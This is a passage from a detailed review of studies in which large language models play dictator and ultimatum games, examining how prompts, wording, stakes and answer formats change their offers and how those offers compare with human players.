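The short system prompts made little difference, except to Mixtral. The long prompt associated with DeepSeek raised giving in four models from four companies, and the one associated with Grok raised it in three. Claude's prompt had no significant effect. Since the same models responded differently to different long prompts, length alone can't explain the increase.

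A company can therefore change how a model divides money without retraining it, and perhaps without intending to. Einwiller and colleagues took the long prompts from a GitHub collection by the user LouisShark. It isn't certain that the companies used these texts. A text circulating online as *DeepSeek-R1 System Prompt* contains instructions to be helpful and harmless, obey Chinese law and stay politically neutral, but nothing about money or sharing. If the experiment used something similar, a general description of a good assistant was enough to increase the gifts.

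The prompts were also a poor match for the models. The experiment gave DeepSeek V3 a prompt for R1, a reasoning model. DeepSeek recommends using the original R1 without a system prompt, and the one it published from its own app for a later version of R1 is two lines giving the assistant's name, its maker and the date. Grok 3 mini was given a prompt for Grok 2, and Gemini 2.0 Flash a prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Long system prompts clearly can change giving, but we can't infer from these results how the commercial products would have behaved.

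In a more controlled experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, told Llama 3.1 8B that it was either a generous or a selfish decision maker and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They calculated its average gift from the probabilities it assigned to possible amounts. The model gave 46.4% with no such description, 49.1% as a generous decision maker and 22.1% as a selfish one. For this model, "generous" seems to mean giving half, so a cue to be generous probably doesn't fully explain the larger gifts under the DeepSeek and Grok prompts.

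### Ten BTC and ten Bitcoin

Gemini gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", although BTC is the abbreviation for Bitcoin and the money at stake was the same. Its answers also varied greatly across the ten phrasings. Its typical gift rose as the sum grew, whereas people tend to give a smaller share of larger sums.

Some of these changes are stranger than others. A person might reasonably divide ten kilograms of rice differently from $10, or $10 differently from a fortune, and Einwiller and colleagues acknowledge that changing the sum or unit slightly changes the task. But ten BTC and ten Bitcoin are the same amount, so a preference about who gets how much can't explain why Gemini treated them differently. This example needs replication because it stands out among many plotted comparisons and comes without a statistical test.

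Economists infer preferences from choices because they expect the same preferences to predict choices in other situations. But Gemini's offer under one wording is a poor guide to its offer under another. Repeating the same prompt many times wouldn't reveal this. For example, in *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked 20 genes from a fixed list. Some models answered very consistently when either of two similar prompts was repeated, but the two prompts produced sets of genes that barely overlapped.

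Rewording doesn't always have such effects. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no statistically reliable shift in any of four models across 262 matched prompts, on a task in which models decide what to deal with first. Two judges had to agree that each new wording kept the meaning and constraints of the original, read naturally and differed substantially from it. Einwiller and colleagues report no comparable check on their ten phrasings, so some of Gemini's variation may reflect differences in meaning.

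The answer format also affects the results. When Wang and colleagues had models choose from a list of 21 options instead of naming any amount, they found significant changes in 55% of their comparisons, which covered four models in five roles. They also found no sign that Llama 3.1 8B, as dictator, gave more than the students. Yet Zhang and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, got an average gift of 46.4% from that model, against about 26% for the students. A gap that large would be hard to miss in the 100 answers that Wang and colleagues collected. The two teams measured the gift differently and probably used different wording, so even a specific model's average gift under a neutral prompt partly reflects the method.

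DeepSeek and Claude look more like players with a stable preference, but their answers would be just as steady if they had only learned to say "half" to any question about dividing something. None of the changes that Einwiller and colleagues made could distinguish these explanations, because half of the sum is the equal split whether the sum is $10 or ten kilograms of rice. The multiplier that Dodivers and Rafai used is a better test, since it makes giving half and equalizing the payoffs different choices.

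Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of a more general disposition. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many small components called features, to find features that differed between the generous and selfish prompts. Under a neutral prompt, shifting these features in the generous direction moved the model's gifts as a dictator towards half, and shifting them in the selfish direction moved the gifts towards zero. The same adjustments affected other games. In the trust game, where a player decides how much to invest with a partner who may return some of the gains, average investment rose from 16.4% to 43.2% with the generous adjustment and fell to 2.8% with the selfish one. Answers to three short arithmetic puzzles hardly changed, so the adjustment did more than make the model choose larger numbers.

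This small Llama model seems to use some of the same internal mechanisms whenever it decides how to treat another player, which is closer to a preference than a separate memorized answer for each game would be. But one word in the prompt can halve its giving, so it is risky to describe any particular offer as the model's preference. Palmer and three co-authors (2025) also found that most models favored equal splits but moved towards maximizing their own payoff when the prompt hid the social context. Ma (2024) found that how closely models matched human giving depended on the model and the prompt, with no clear pattern.

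### Models that classify their own answers

Einwiller and colleagues let the models answer in free text so they could also study the language. Under every system prompt, DeepSeek used more words such as "because" and "therefore" when it proposed an equal split than when it favored one side. The researchers take DeepSeek's more varied language as a sign of deeper reasoning, but a count of connecting words can't show whether the reasons led to the decision or came afterwards.

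Each model also converted its own free-text answers into numbers. Einwiller and colleagues decided against a panel of judges to keep this first study simple, and they mention no human check. A model could easily confuse the amount it keeps with the amount it gives, which would turn a gift of $3 into a gift of $7 but leave an equal split unchanged. The finding that most models center on half is therefore fairly safe from this error. The findings that Grok, Gemini and Llama gave more than half and that Qwen tended to keep more are less certain, especially for Qwen, a small model that may also have been a weak judge. One independent judge for all eight models, checked against a sample of human readings, would have made these results easier to trust.

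There are also no counts of how many answers each model refused or garbled. If a model refused 40 times under one system prompt and never under another, part of any difference between the results under the two prompts could come from which answers remained. Wang and colleagues found that only four of the 12 published experiments they reviewed reported the share of invalid answers, and they recommend that researchers always publish it.

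The choice of models also limits the results. Several were the small or inexpensive versions in their families, and Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3 and Mixtral were already old when the study appeared. Newer models have since overtaken all eight, so their individual behavior is weak evidence about current systems. The study also had no new human participants. Its human benchmark is Engel's average, from people who never saw these ten phrasings or had to divide Bitcoin. People react to wording too, and without a human group playing the same versions, we can't tell whether Gemini is more sensitive to wording than people are or just sensitive to different changes.

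Einwiller and colleagues suggest several reasons for the generosity: biases from training, a lack of self-interest or goals, and reliance on fairness as a safe answer. They consider these hard to separate, and their results don't clearly favor one. Reliance on fairness as a safe answer could explain why DeepSeek and Claude settle on half, but not the gifts above half. A lack of self-interest could explain why Gemini doesn't hold back when the sum is large, but not why DeepSeek and Claude settle on half. Differences in training might explain both patterns, but no two of the eight models differ only in training, since they also vary in size and age.

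## Ultimatum offers above half, and little variation within each condition

Three of the models that Einwiller and colleagues tested often gave more than half as dictators, and Gemini 1.5 Pro offered $90 to $99 of $100 as a proposer in Xie and colleagues' study. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) also found offers above half in the ultimatum game and tried to explain them. They systematically varied the sum and the players and repeated every combination many times, so variation within each condition can be measured separately from variation between conditions.

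### Six models in sixteen conditions

They tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller commercial model from OpenAI, and five models that anyone can download: Google's Gemma 3 27B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.

The sum was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The model either decided for itself or advised a person, and the responder was either another AI or a person. Combined with the four sums, these options made 16 conditions. Each repetition started from a fresh context, and the model had to return a short rationale followed by two amounts, labelled "keep" and "distribute". Araujo and Uhlig discarded answers that were incomplete or whose two amounts did not add up to the sum.

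Across all 16 conditions, GPT-5-mini offered 7.5% on average, Gemma 23.2%, DeepSeek 33.1%, the large Llama 44.1%, Mistral 62.3% and the small Llama 67.9%. The large Llama's average is the closest to what human proposers offer, a little over 40%, but its offers in the separate conditions show that this average is misleading.

Araujo and Uhlig summarize those offers with regressions. The most detailed one fits a separate straight line for each pairing, with the offer rising or falling by a fixed number of percentage points each time the sum grows tenfold. Adding up its coefficients gives the following offers at $10, as percentages of the sum:

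| Model | For itself, to an AI | For itself, to a person | Advising, to an AI | Advising, to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 54 | 50 | 10 | 49 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50 | 11 | −1 | −2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9 | 17 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 | 81 | 100 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92 | 113 | 7 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 57 | 78 | 70 | 70 |

The table includes impossible offers of 113% and −2% because the real averages do not lie exactly on straight lines, so all its figures are approximate. The differences between pairings are still far too large to come from a poor fit. For example, the large Llama gives away nearly everything when it decides for itself but recommends giving almost nothing when it advises a person.

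Araujo and Uhlig describe this as a fall from about 92% to 20%. Those figures come from a simpler regression, which assumes that advising a person changes the offer by the same amount regardless of the responder or the sum. The detailed regression drops that assumption and gives 7% instead of 20%.

The cause of the fall is less clear, because the prompts differ in more than the players. The message begins "I need your help with an economic problem" when the model advises a person, but doesn't mention economics when the model decides for itself. The word "economic" might steer a model towards the textbook answer, which is to offer as little as possible. Araujo and Uhlig kept their prompts simple to avoid priming the models, but they used only one wording for each pairing, so they can't separate the effect of this sentence from the effect of advising someone.

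Offers also varied with the sum at stake. When DeepSeek played for itself against another AI, its fitted offer fell from 54% of $10 to 6% of $10,000. The offer Gemma recommended to a person facing an AI rose from about nothing at $10 to 86% at $10,000. An experiment that used only $100, like the one by Mei and colleagues, would not have shown either change.

### Why more than half is not equal

The January draft of the paper calls offers above half "hyper-fair". The term is misleading if fairness means equality, because an offer of $90 out of $100 is as unequal as an offer of $10.

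A standard model of people who dislike inequality shows the problem more precisely. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed it in 1999, and Araujo and Uhlig cite their paper when they describe how people play. If x is a player's own payoff and y is the other player's, the player's utility is

$$U = x - \alpha\max(y-x,\,0) - \beta\max(x-y,\,0)$$

Here α ≥ 0 measures how much the player minds having less than the other, and β ≥ 0 how much the player minds having more. Once the offer has reached half, giving the responder another dollar costs the proposer a dollar and widens the gap by two dollars, so the proposer's utility falls by 1 + 2α. If the responder would accept either amount, the proposer therefore prefers offering $50 to offering $60, however strongly the proposer dislikes inequality.

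Offers above half therefore need a different explanation from equal splits. Araujo and Uhlig call offering more than half the "altruistic mode", alongside a "Spock mode" of maximizing one's own payoff and a "human mode" of sharing about equally. The label describes the size of the offers, and Araujo and Uhlig have changed their explanation of the motive.

### Politeness or fear of rejection

In their January 2026 draft, Araujo and Uhlig suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback over-corrects for politeness. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, which published the draft as a working paper, gives the same explanation in its summary. The National Bureau of Economic Research first issued the paper with an abstract that began like the draft's. Araujo and Uhlig have since revised that abstract. It now describes the models' reasoning as puzzling to a human observer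 and states that the generous offers "actually reflect acceptance risk".

Araujo and Uhlig read the rationales for the generous offers and found that avoiding rejection was the dominant theme, a finding the revision gives more prominence than the draft did. In many rationales, the models treat rejection as the main danger and recommend giving up more to make acceptance likelier. In others, they note that the responder's needs or minimum are unknown and choose a generous offer as the safe option. They mention "fairness" mostly as a way to get the offer accepted. Mistral, advising a person who faced an AI, recommended keeping $1 and giving $9 to raise the chance of a "non-zero distribution".

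These texts are weak evidence about what produced the offers. The draft warns that a rationale does not prove that the model calculated anything, which is hard to reconcile with the word "actually" in the revised abstract. Many models' texts still mentioned fairness after their offers had moved away from equal splits. Some cited tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, although this game has only one round. Araujo and Uhlig also list as a mistake the claim that a very generous split is a Nash equilibrium, but the claim is technically defensible because any offer can be a Nash equilibrium if subgame perfection is not required.

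The offers themselves provide a better test. Suppose a selfish proposer is choosing between $50 and a larger offer of s dollars out of $100. The larger offer earns at most 100 − s, so it can be the better choice only if

$$P(\text{responder accepts } 50) < \frac{100-s}{50}$$

For an offer of $90, the right-hand side is 20%, so a proposer would have to believe that four out of five responders turn down an equal split. Responders almost never turn one down. Very generous offers can even be riskier than equal ones. Bargaining researchers have long known that responders sometimes refuse such offers, and *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) attributes these refusals to responders who find the offer manipulative or insincere.

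The models might make high offers to AI responders to avoid rejection. Araujo and Uhlig asked each model for the lowest share it would accept. When the large Llama was deciding for itself and another AI was dividing $10, it would have accepted about 2%, but as the proposer in the same pairing it offered 92%. If it offered that much to avoid rejection, it was not assuming that the other AI would accept as little as it would.

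Rejection would be a more realistic risk with Mistral, whose minimum acceptable offer averaged 46.7%. The published standard error implies a standard deviation of about 17 points. If the minimums followed a bell curve, about 58% of such responders would accept $50 of $100 and about 79% would accept $60. Offering $60 would earn the proposer slightly more on average, roughly $32 against $29. So the risk of rejection can justify Mistral offering a copy of itself somewhat more than half, but not $90, which would leave the proposer with $10 at most.

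Araujo and Uhlig also calculate how much of the attainable payoff each proposer loses, assuming that people reject anything below 25% and that an AI responder has the same minimum as the model making the offer. All six models lose a lot, which the draft takes as further evidence that they put acceptance ahead of profit. But the measure also counts losses from offers that are too low, which a model that put acceptance first would not make. DeepSeek loses 100% when it advises a person facing an AI, because it recommends offering about 10%, while its own minimum as responder would be between 13% and 27%. Gemma loses 100% when it advises a person facing another person, also because its offers are too low.

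People don't always maximize their earnings either. *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* (2018) cites an analysis by Lin and Sunder in which 60% of human proposers offered more than the most profitable amount. So when a model forgoes money, that alone is poor evidence of an effect specific to chat training.

The politeness account doesn't easily explain the pattern across roles either. An assistant that has learned to put others first might give away its own money and protect a user's, as the large Llama did. But Mistral and the small Llama also recommended that users give most of their $10 to an AI, which doesn't help the user. Chat training alone doesn't produce large offers, since GPT-5-mini is also a chat model and offered the least of the six. The experiment can't show what training added because it had no base models for comparison.

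The two accounts are compatible, because training could lead a model to give too much weight to the risk of refusal. Removing the veto while keeping the rest of the prompt would help test this, since the extra generosity should disappear if it is a response to the risk of rejection. Two other studies suggest that it often would not. Einwiller and colleagues found gifts above half even without a veto, and Polachek and colleagues found that only five of ten models offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game.

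### "Keep" and "distribute"

Some of the offers may also be mistakes. The user's message gives the proposer $10 "to distribute" between two players, which refers to the whole sum, but in the answer template "distribute" means only the responder's part. A model that mixes up the labels could report a $1 offer as $9. Requiring the amounts to add up to $10 doesn't catch this error, because the total is the same in either order.

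The large Llama's results look like such a swap. When it decides for itself, it offers another AI 92% at $10. If we exchange the amounts offered and kept, the offer becomes 8%, close to the 7% it recommends to a person in that position. This is only a match between two fitted numbers, but a swap would explain the reversal without any change of motive.

In Mistral's rationale, by contrast, the proposer explicitly keeps $1 and the AI receives $9, so the labels in that answer match the stated plan. Araujo and Uhlig conclude from the rationales that the generous offers are not errors, but one quoted example can't establish this for thousands of answers, and they do not report how often the amounts in the rationales matched those in the template. A researcher could check that from the existing data, or rerun the game with a clearer format. Zhang and colleagues, for example, ask a proposer for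 a single number x, defined as the amount given to the other player.

A model can also report its plan correctly and still misunderstand the game. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open-weight models on an altered ultimatum game in which a responder who refuses receives 40 points out of 100, so rejecting any offer below 40 earns more points than accepting it. Given a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50, only one model switched from rejecting to accepting at the right place. Two moved their minimum acceptable offer in the wrong direction, and three had no clear minimum. In a separate prisoner's dilemma test, reversing the order in which the two actions were listed lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points.

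This kind of confusion is most plausible for the small Llama and Mistral. They are the two smallest models whose sizes are public, and the only two that gave more than half in every pairing at $10. It is less plausible for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, unless the template misled it too.

### Separating the two kinds of spread

None of these accounts explains why a model should choose the same generous amount each time. A proposer who fears rejection, or one who is being polite, could offer $60, $75 or $90. To see how much the answers varied within conditions, we need to split the total variance by condition. As in the earlier split within and between people, the total variance of the offers equals the average variance within conditions plus the variance of the condition averages. Conditions with more answers count for proportionally more in both terms.

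Suppose a model always offers 20 in one condition and 90 in another, and a researcher samples both conditions equally often. The overall average is 55, and every offer is 35 away from it, so the pooled standard deviation is 35. All of that variation comes from the difference between the conditions, because the model never varies its offer within either one.

A model that chose between 20 and 90 at random in both conditions would produce the same pooled chart and the same standard deviation, but both conditions would average 55 and all of the variance would lie within them. Pooled answers alone don't distinguish the two models. They can therefore look as varied as a human population's even if the model gives only one answer in each condition.

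Most of the models that Araujo and Uhlig tested resemble the first of these imaginary models. The researchers began with 100 repetitions per condition and cut the number to 50 because the answers and rationales varied so little. In their plots, only Mistral and, to a lesser extent, GPT-5-mini show much spread within conditions.

The published regressions allow a rough estimate of the variation within conditions. Multiplying the standard error of a model's average answer by the square root of the number of answers gives the pooled standard deviation. The detailed regression also reports R², the share of the variance explained by the sum and the players. The unexplained variance is an upper limit on the variance within conditions, because it also includes any gaps between the fitted straight lines and the condition averages.

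| Model | Pooled standard deviation | Variance explained by sum and players | Standard deviation within conditions, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 19 | 94% | 5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 | 89% | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12 | 29% | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23 | 84% | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45 | 85% | 17 |
| Mistral 7B | 21 | 14% | 20 |

DeepSeek's standard deviation is 19 points when conditions are pooled, but at most about 5 points within a typical condition. The pooled figure is close to the roughly $21 implied for the students in the MobLab dictator game. The games differ, but the comparison shows how easily pooling could make a model seem as varied as people.

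R² is a proportion, and GPT-5-mini's offers stayed low in every condition, so its low R² doesn't mean that its answers were wildly scattered. Its within-condition spread is at most 10 points, a limit similar to the small Llama's. The large Llama's limit of 17 points is probably much too high, because the regression predicts an offer of 113% and so has clearly missed some of the condition averages.

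Mistral and the small Llama both offered well over half on average, but Mistral's answers to the same prompt varied widely and the small Llama's did not. Whatever makes a model's offers high therefore does not necessarily make them consistent.

The January draft does not report the sampling temperature, which could account for some of the repetition. Temperature affects some models much more than others. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests models on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Raising the temperature from 0.25 to the highest usable setting increased the share of replies with the less common choice from 9.3% to 31.4% for Qwen3.8, but only from 1.5% to 6.9% for Gemma 4. In a language task, *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) reports that a model's ratings stayed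 highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2. A low temperature might therefore explain narrow answers from one of the six models but not from another.

Repetition within conditions also makes the published averages look more certain than they are. The standard error of 0.6 points for Gemma's 23.2% average assumes that its 1,600 answers are independent. But they come from only 16 conditions, and 100 nearly identical answers to one prompt are little help in predicting the answers to another. Treating each condition as one observation raises the standard error to about 6 points.

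The same caution applies to *Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026), which repeated the design with newer products (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini). It reports offers between 30% and 47%, with none of the earlier extremes. If that range refers to averages over all conditions, it does not rule out extreme offers in some of them. The large Llama's average of 44.1% also falls within it. Gu finds that offers rise by 4 to 25 percentage points when the responder is human, and suggests that alignment training has pulled the models towards human norms. Araujo and Uhlig, in their draft, blamed much the same training for pushing offers above half. Neither study compares a model before and after that training.

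## Two 2026 comparisons of ten models with human players

Araujo and Uhlig found that one model could offer most of a small sum and almost none of a large one, but they had no human players who faced the same sums and read the same text for comparison. In April 2026, Polachek and colleagues provided such a comparison, using ten models and the 916 villagers in Steffen Andersen's experiment in Northeast India. A second comparison, from the Higher School of Economics in Perm, Russia, also covers ten models, and in it the dictator can take money as well as give it.

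### A human benchmark of 19%

Half of Andersen's participants, 458 people, were proposers in the ultimatum game. Each divided 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees. At local wages, the smallest sum was worth about an hour and a half of work and the largest about 1,600 hours. The average offer fell from 24.2% of 20 rupees to 17.4% of 200, 14.4% of 2,000 and 12.1% of 20,000. Only 24 people divided the largest sum, so the last figure is the least certain.

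Across all four sums, the average offer was 19%, less than half the roughly 40% that human proposers usually offer. The instructions probably account for part of the gap. Andersen and colleagues wanted low offers so that they could also study how responders react to them. They therefore wrote in the instructions that a responder who cares about money should accept anything, and that "a proposer should offer the minimum possible amount".

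The models received the same advice. "More generous than people" in this study therefore means offering more than the villagers' 19%, and nine of the ten models offered less than the usual human 40%. The villagers are still the right comparison, since they and the models received nearly the same text. But the offers reflect both how generous a player is and how readily the player follows advice not to share, so a model that offers 35% may be fairer than the villagers or just less likely to follow the advice.

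### What the ten models offered

The models divided the same four sums as the villagers, plus a fifth sum of 200,000 rupees. Each model was told that it already had either nothing or 493 rupees, the average that some of the villagers had earned in an earlier task. Across both wealth levels, each model gave up to 300 answers for each sum in each game.

The table shows averages over the five sums, as percentages of the sum. The standard deviations, calculated from the published standard errors, show how much the answers typically varied for the same sum. They combine the two wealth levels, so they can overstate the spread within a condition. The last column gives the effect, in percentage points, of an extra sentence discussed below.

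| Player | Dictator: average | Dictator: standard deviation | Proposer: average | Proposer: standard deviation | Effect of extra sentence on offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34 | 19 | 45 | 9 | +0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 | 16 | 37 | 7 | +0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41 | 7 | 37 | 3 | −6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 8 | 35 | 14 | +5.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 | 20 | 25 | 18 | −2.5 |
| GPT-4 | 49 | 5 | 22 | 15 | +15.0 |
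| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3 | 3 | 19 | 13 | +20.7 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35 | 20 | 5 | 11 | +30.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9 | +7.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 | +3.4 |
| Villagers | – | – | 19 | 14 | – |

Two of the model names are doubtful. The appendix identifies "GPT-5.1" as an August 2025 version of GPT-5, and "Opus 4.1" as Opus 4.5. The text is also inconsistent about which models were generous. At one point it lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K1.5 among those that offered significantly more than people did, although Kimi offered about 5%.

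GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 made higher average offers than the villagers at all four shared sums. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro made lower average offers at all four. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Opus and Kimi averaged higher at some sums and lower at others.

The emphasis on fairness in internet text can't fully explain the generous offers, because the models that offered 2% and 4% presumably learned from similar text.

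### More for a recipient who cannot refuse

Only five models offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, as strategic self-interest would suggest: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Opus, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. At 200,000 rupees, GPT-3.5 Turbo instead offered more in the dictator game. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that works out how little it can offer without being refused, gave almost nothing as a dictator, averaging 0.1% of 20 rupees and practically zero for every larger sum.

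The other five generally gave more when the recipient had no veto. GPT-4 gave 49% as a dictator and offered 22% as a proposer. It therefore did distinguish the two games, though Polachek and colleagues take this as a failure to do so. Neither selfishness nor a norm of equal division predicts a lower offer when the recipient can veto it.

The advice in the instructions might explain the reversal. Both versions recommend offering the smallest possible amount, but the ultimatum version includes a longer argument that a responder should accept any positive offer. If GPT-4 made low offers because it followed that argument, the offers reveal little about its understanding of the veto. Rerunning both games without the advice would test this.

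Mei and colleagues found that an earlier version of GPT-4 always gave $50 in the dictator game when the instructions made no recommendation. In this comparison, the instructions recommended giving as little as possible, and GPT-4 still gave about half. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o also gave more than 40% on average, but Opus and DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing. No people played this version, so we don't know how far the recommendation would have lowered human gifts below the usual 28%.

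### Larger sums and one-rupee offers

The villagers offered a smaller share as the sum grew. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose average percentage offered fell with every increase in the sum, from 5.9% of 20 rupees to nothing at 200,000. Polachek and colleagues suggest that the model can take the size of the stakes into account.

Most of the decline has a simpler explanation. One rupee is 5% of 20 rupees, 0.5% of 200 and 0.05% of 2,000, so a model that always offered one rupee, whatever the stakes, would show a steady fall in percentage terms. Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to this, with average offers of about 1.2 rupees out of 20, 2.6 out of 200 and 6 out of 2,000. Kimi offered exactly one rupee in every answer for the two smallest sums.

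Most of the other models changed their offers erratically. Opus offered 23% of 20 rupees, 37% of 200 and 8% of 2,000. In the dictator game, GPT-5.1 gave 46% of 20 rupees, 13% of 2,000 and 47% of 200,000. A person might become more selfish as the stakes rise, or more generous once there is plenty for both, but it is hard to think of a motive for becoming more selfish and then generous again as the stakes keep rising.

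The models also reacted to the 493 rupees, which had no significant effect on the villagers. Kimi, the extreme case, offered 19% of 2,000 rupees on average, with a standard deviation of about 24 points. Having the 493 rupees lowered its offers by an estimated 7.9 points averaged over all five sums, and its offers for the other sums were so small that nearly the whole drop must have occurred at 2,000 rupees. Kimi must therefore have offered about 38% of the 2,000 rupees when it had no money and almost nothing when it had 493 rupees, and this difference accounts for most of the variation in those offers.

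### Sonnet's single answers

Sonnet 4.5 hardly varied within conditions. As a dictator, it gave exactly half of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees and exactly 20% of 2,000 rupees, in all 300 answers for each sum. It gave an average of 35% of 20,000 rupees, but the published test statistic fits 150 answers at 20% and 150 at 50%. Each wealth level accounts for 150 answers, so Sonnet probably gave one of these shares when it had no money and the other when it had 493 rupees.

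Its ultimatum offers were nearly as uniform. It always offered 40% of 200 rupees, 40% of 2,000 and 30% of 20,000. The published figures for the other two sums are consistent with offers varying in only one of the ten ultimatum conditions.

Sonnet's answers have an extremely narrow distribution, but the model has no fixed preference for the equal split. If a norm of equal division produced these answers, we would expect Sonnet to choose half of 2,000 rupees as well as half of 200. The model repeats itself just as much when its answer is 20%, so explaining why models choose half would not explain the repetition.

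Other models' offers varied much more. For a given sum, the offers of GPT-4o and GPT-4 had standard deviations of 14 and 15 percentage points, about the same as the villagers' 14. Allowing for the effect of wealth lowers both models' figures to about 13. GPT-4's average offer was also close to the villagers', at 22% against 19%, but its offers rose from 17% of 20 rupees to 32% of 2,000, while the villagers' fell from 24% to 14%.

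GPT-4's results also show that a model's responses can vary more in one game than in another. At the same default temperature, its standard deviation was about 5 points as a dictator and 15 as a proposer, so low temperature alone can't explain why its dictator gifts varied so little.

DeepSeek-R1's offers were spread differently. Its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee, but it often offered much more. When dividing 200,000 rupees, it offered 2.2% on average, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Offering almost nothing nine times out of ten and about a quarter of the sum the rest of the time would produce those figures.

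GPT-3.5 Turbo's figures are less reliable than the others because only 1,220 of its 1,500 ultimatum answers were usable, while most of the models lost none or almost none.

### Asking again for a human answer

Every prompt began with an instruction to respond as if the model were human. In a second version of the ultimatum game, Polachek and colleagues repeated that instruction just before the model named its offer, expecting offers to rise. Seven models offered more, although the increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro was only half a point. GPT-5.1 hardly changed, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Sonnet offered less.

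Polachek and colleagues conclude that the models were reacting to wording and not taking account of how people behave. They argue that most of the models that raised their offers were already offering more than the villagers. This is only partly true, because DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Kimi offered much less than the villagers on average, and Opus offered the same.

The conclusion also depends on which people the models were supposed to imitate. With the extra sentence, the average offers of six models (Kimi, GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Opus, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1) were between 35% and 45%. Without it, their averages ranged from 5% to 45%. So the extra sentence moved several models' offers away from those of Andersen's villagers and towards those of people in ordinary ultimatum games.

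These models may have learned fairly accurately what people offer on average, and the reminder may have made them rely on that more than on the advice to offer the minimum. Or they may just associate "human" with kindness. These explanations are hard to tell apart in the ultimatum game, where people usually offer close to an equal split. They would imply different offers in the dictator game, where people usually give about 28%, but the study used the extra sentence only in the ultimatum game.

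The reminder affected the spread quite differently from one model to another. The regressions, which allow for the sum and for wealth, leave Opus with a standard deviation of about 15 points without the extra sentence and about 3 with it. Opus's average offer meanwhile doubled, to about 39%. Kimi's average rose even more, but its standard deviation also rose, from about 13 points to 18. DeepSeek-R1's went from about 8 to 13. (These figures count any poor fit between the regression and the averages as spread, so they are rough.)

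With the extra sentence, Sonnet's offers became identical, at 30% in all 1,500 answers, for every sum and at both wealth levels. This does not violate the instruction, because the prompt asks for one person's offer. But a model that treated the request for human behavior as a request for human variety would have varied its offers more.

### When the dictator may also take

*Comparative analysis of large language models and human behavior in the Dictator Game*, by Elena Shenkman, Petr Parshakov and Nikita Matkin, appeared in the *Journal of the New Economic Association* in 2026. This Perm study tested ten models from the United States, China and Russia. According to the Russian news portal Rambler, the models gave 41 to 68% more than people when they could only give. When they could also take, the models took 29% less often than people on average, and took smaller amounts when they did.

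These percentages are relative to human behavior. A newspaper report on the study, Российская газета's *Нейросети значительно охотнее человека готовы помочь с финансами* (2026), gives the human benchmark as a gift of 28 to 30%. If the comparison uses that benchmark, the models gave roughly 40 to 50% of the sum, again close to half.

Giving dictators the option to take money from the recipient tests whether their gifts reflect a stable preference about who gets how much. Suppose a dictator prefers giving $2.50 to giving nothing. Adding the option to take $1 leaves both choices available, so a dictator who doesn't want to take should still give $2.50. But in John List's experiment, the peak at $2.50 disappeared when this option was added, even though few dictators took anything.

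Keeping everything is the most selfish choice in the ordinary game, but it looks moderate when the dictator can also take money from the other player. Some people who give in the ordinary game may therefore want to avoid the most selfish option more than they want the other player to have money. A model that responds to how selfish a choice looks beside the alternatives should also give less when taking is possible, while a model that only equalizes payoffs should give the same amount.

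List's version has another advantage for testing models, because the dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with $5. A model that has only learned to give away half its money would give $5 and end up with half as much as the recipient. The unequal start therefore serves the same purpose as the multiplier that Dodivers and Rafai used.

A model could take less often than people and still cut its gifts as sharply as they do when taking is allowed. Comparing each model's gifts with and without the option to take is therefore more informative than comparing how often models and people take.

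The result counts against a strict norm of equal division, because a player who always equalizes payoffs would never take from someone who had no more than they did. If "29% less often" is a relative figure, the models took at about 71% of the human rate. For example, if 40 of every 100 people took something, about 28 of every 100 model answers would have too. This is an average, so some models may never have taken anything while others took often.

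The Perm researchers also studied the models' explanations. Those for larger gifts included words such as "trust", "fairness" and "equality", while those for smaller gifts mentioned "rationality" or getting the most for oneself. Like the rationales that Araujo and Uhlig collected, these explanations don't show what led to the choices. Parshakov warns against calling the behavior altruism in the human sense. In his view, the models have no preferences or motives of their own, and their choices reflect how developers trained and configured them.

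### Conflicting results within model families

A second study from the Perm group gives a different ranking. In *Гендерные различия в игре диктатора* ("Gender differences in the dictator game"), Parshakov, Paklina and colleagues (2026) had five models divide $10 while playing the roles of participants with different profiles. Over 1,000 decisions, the models gave an average of $3.57 as men and $4.18 as women. In the 1998 experiment that the study adapts, human men gave an average of $0.82 and women $1.60.

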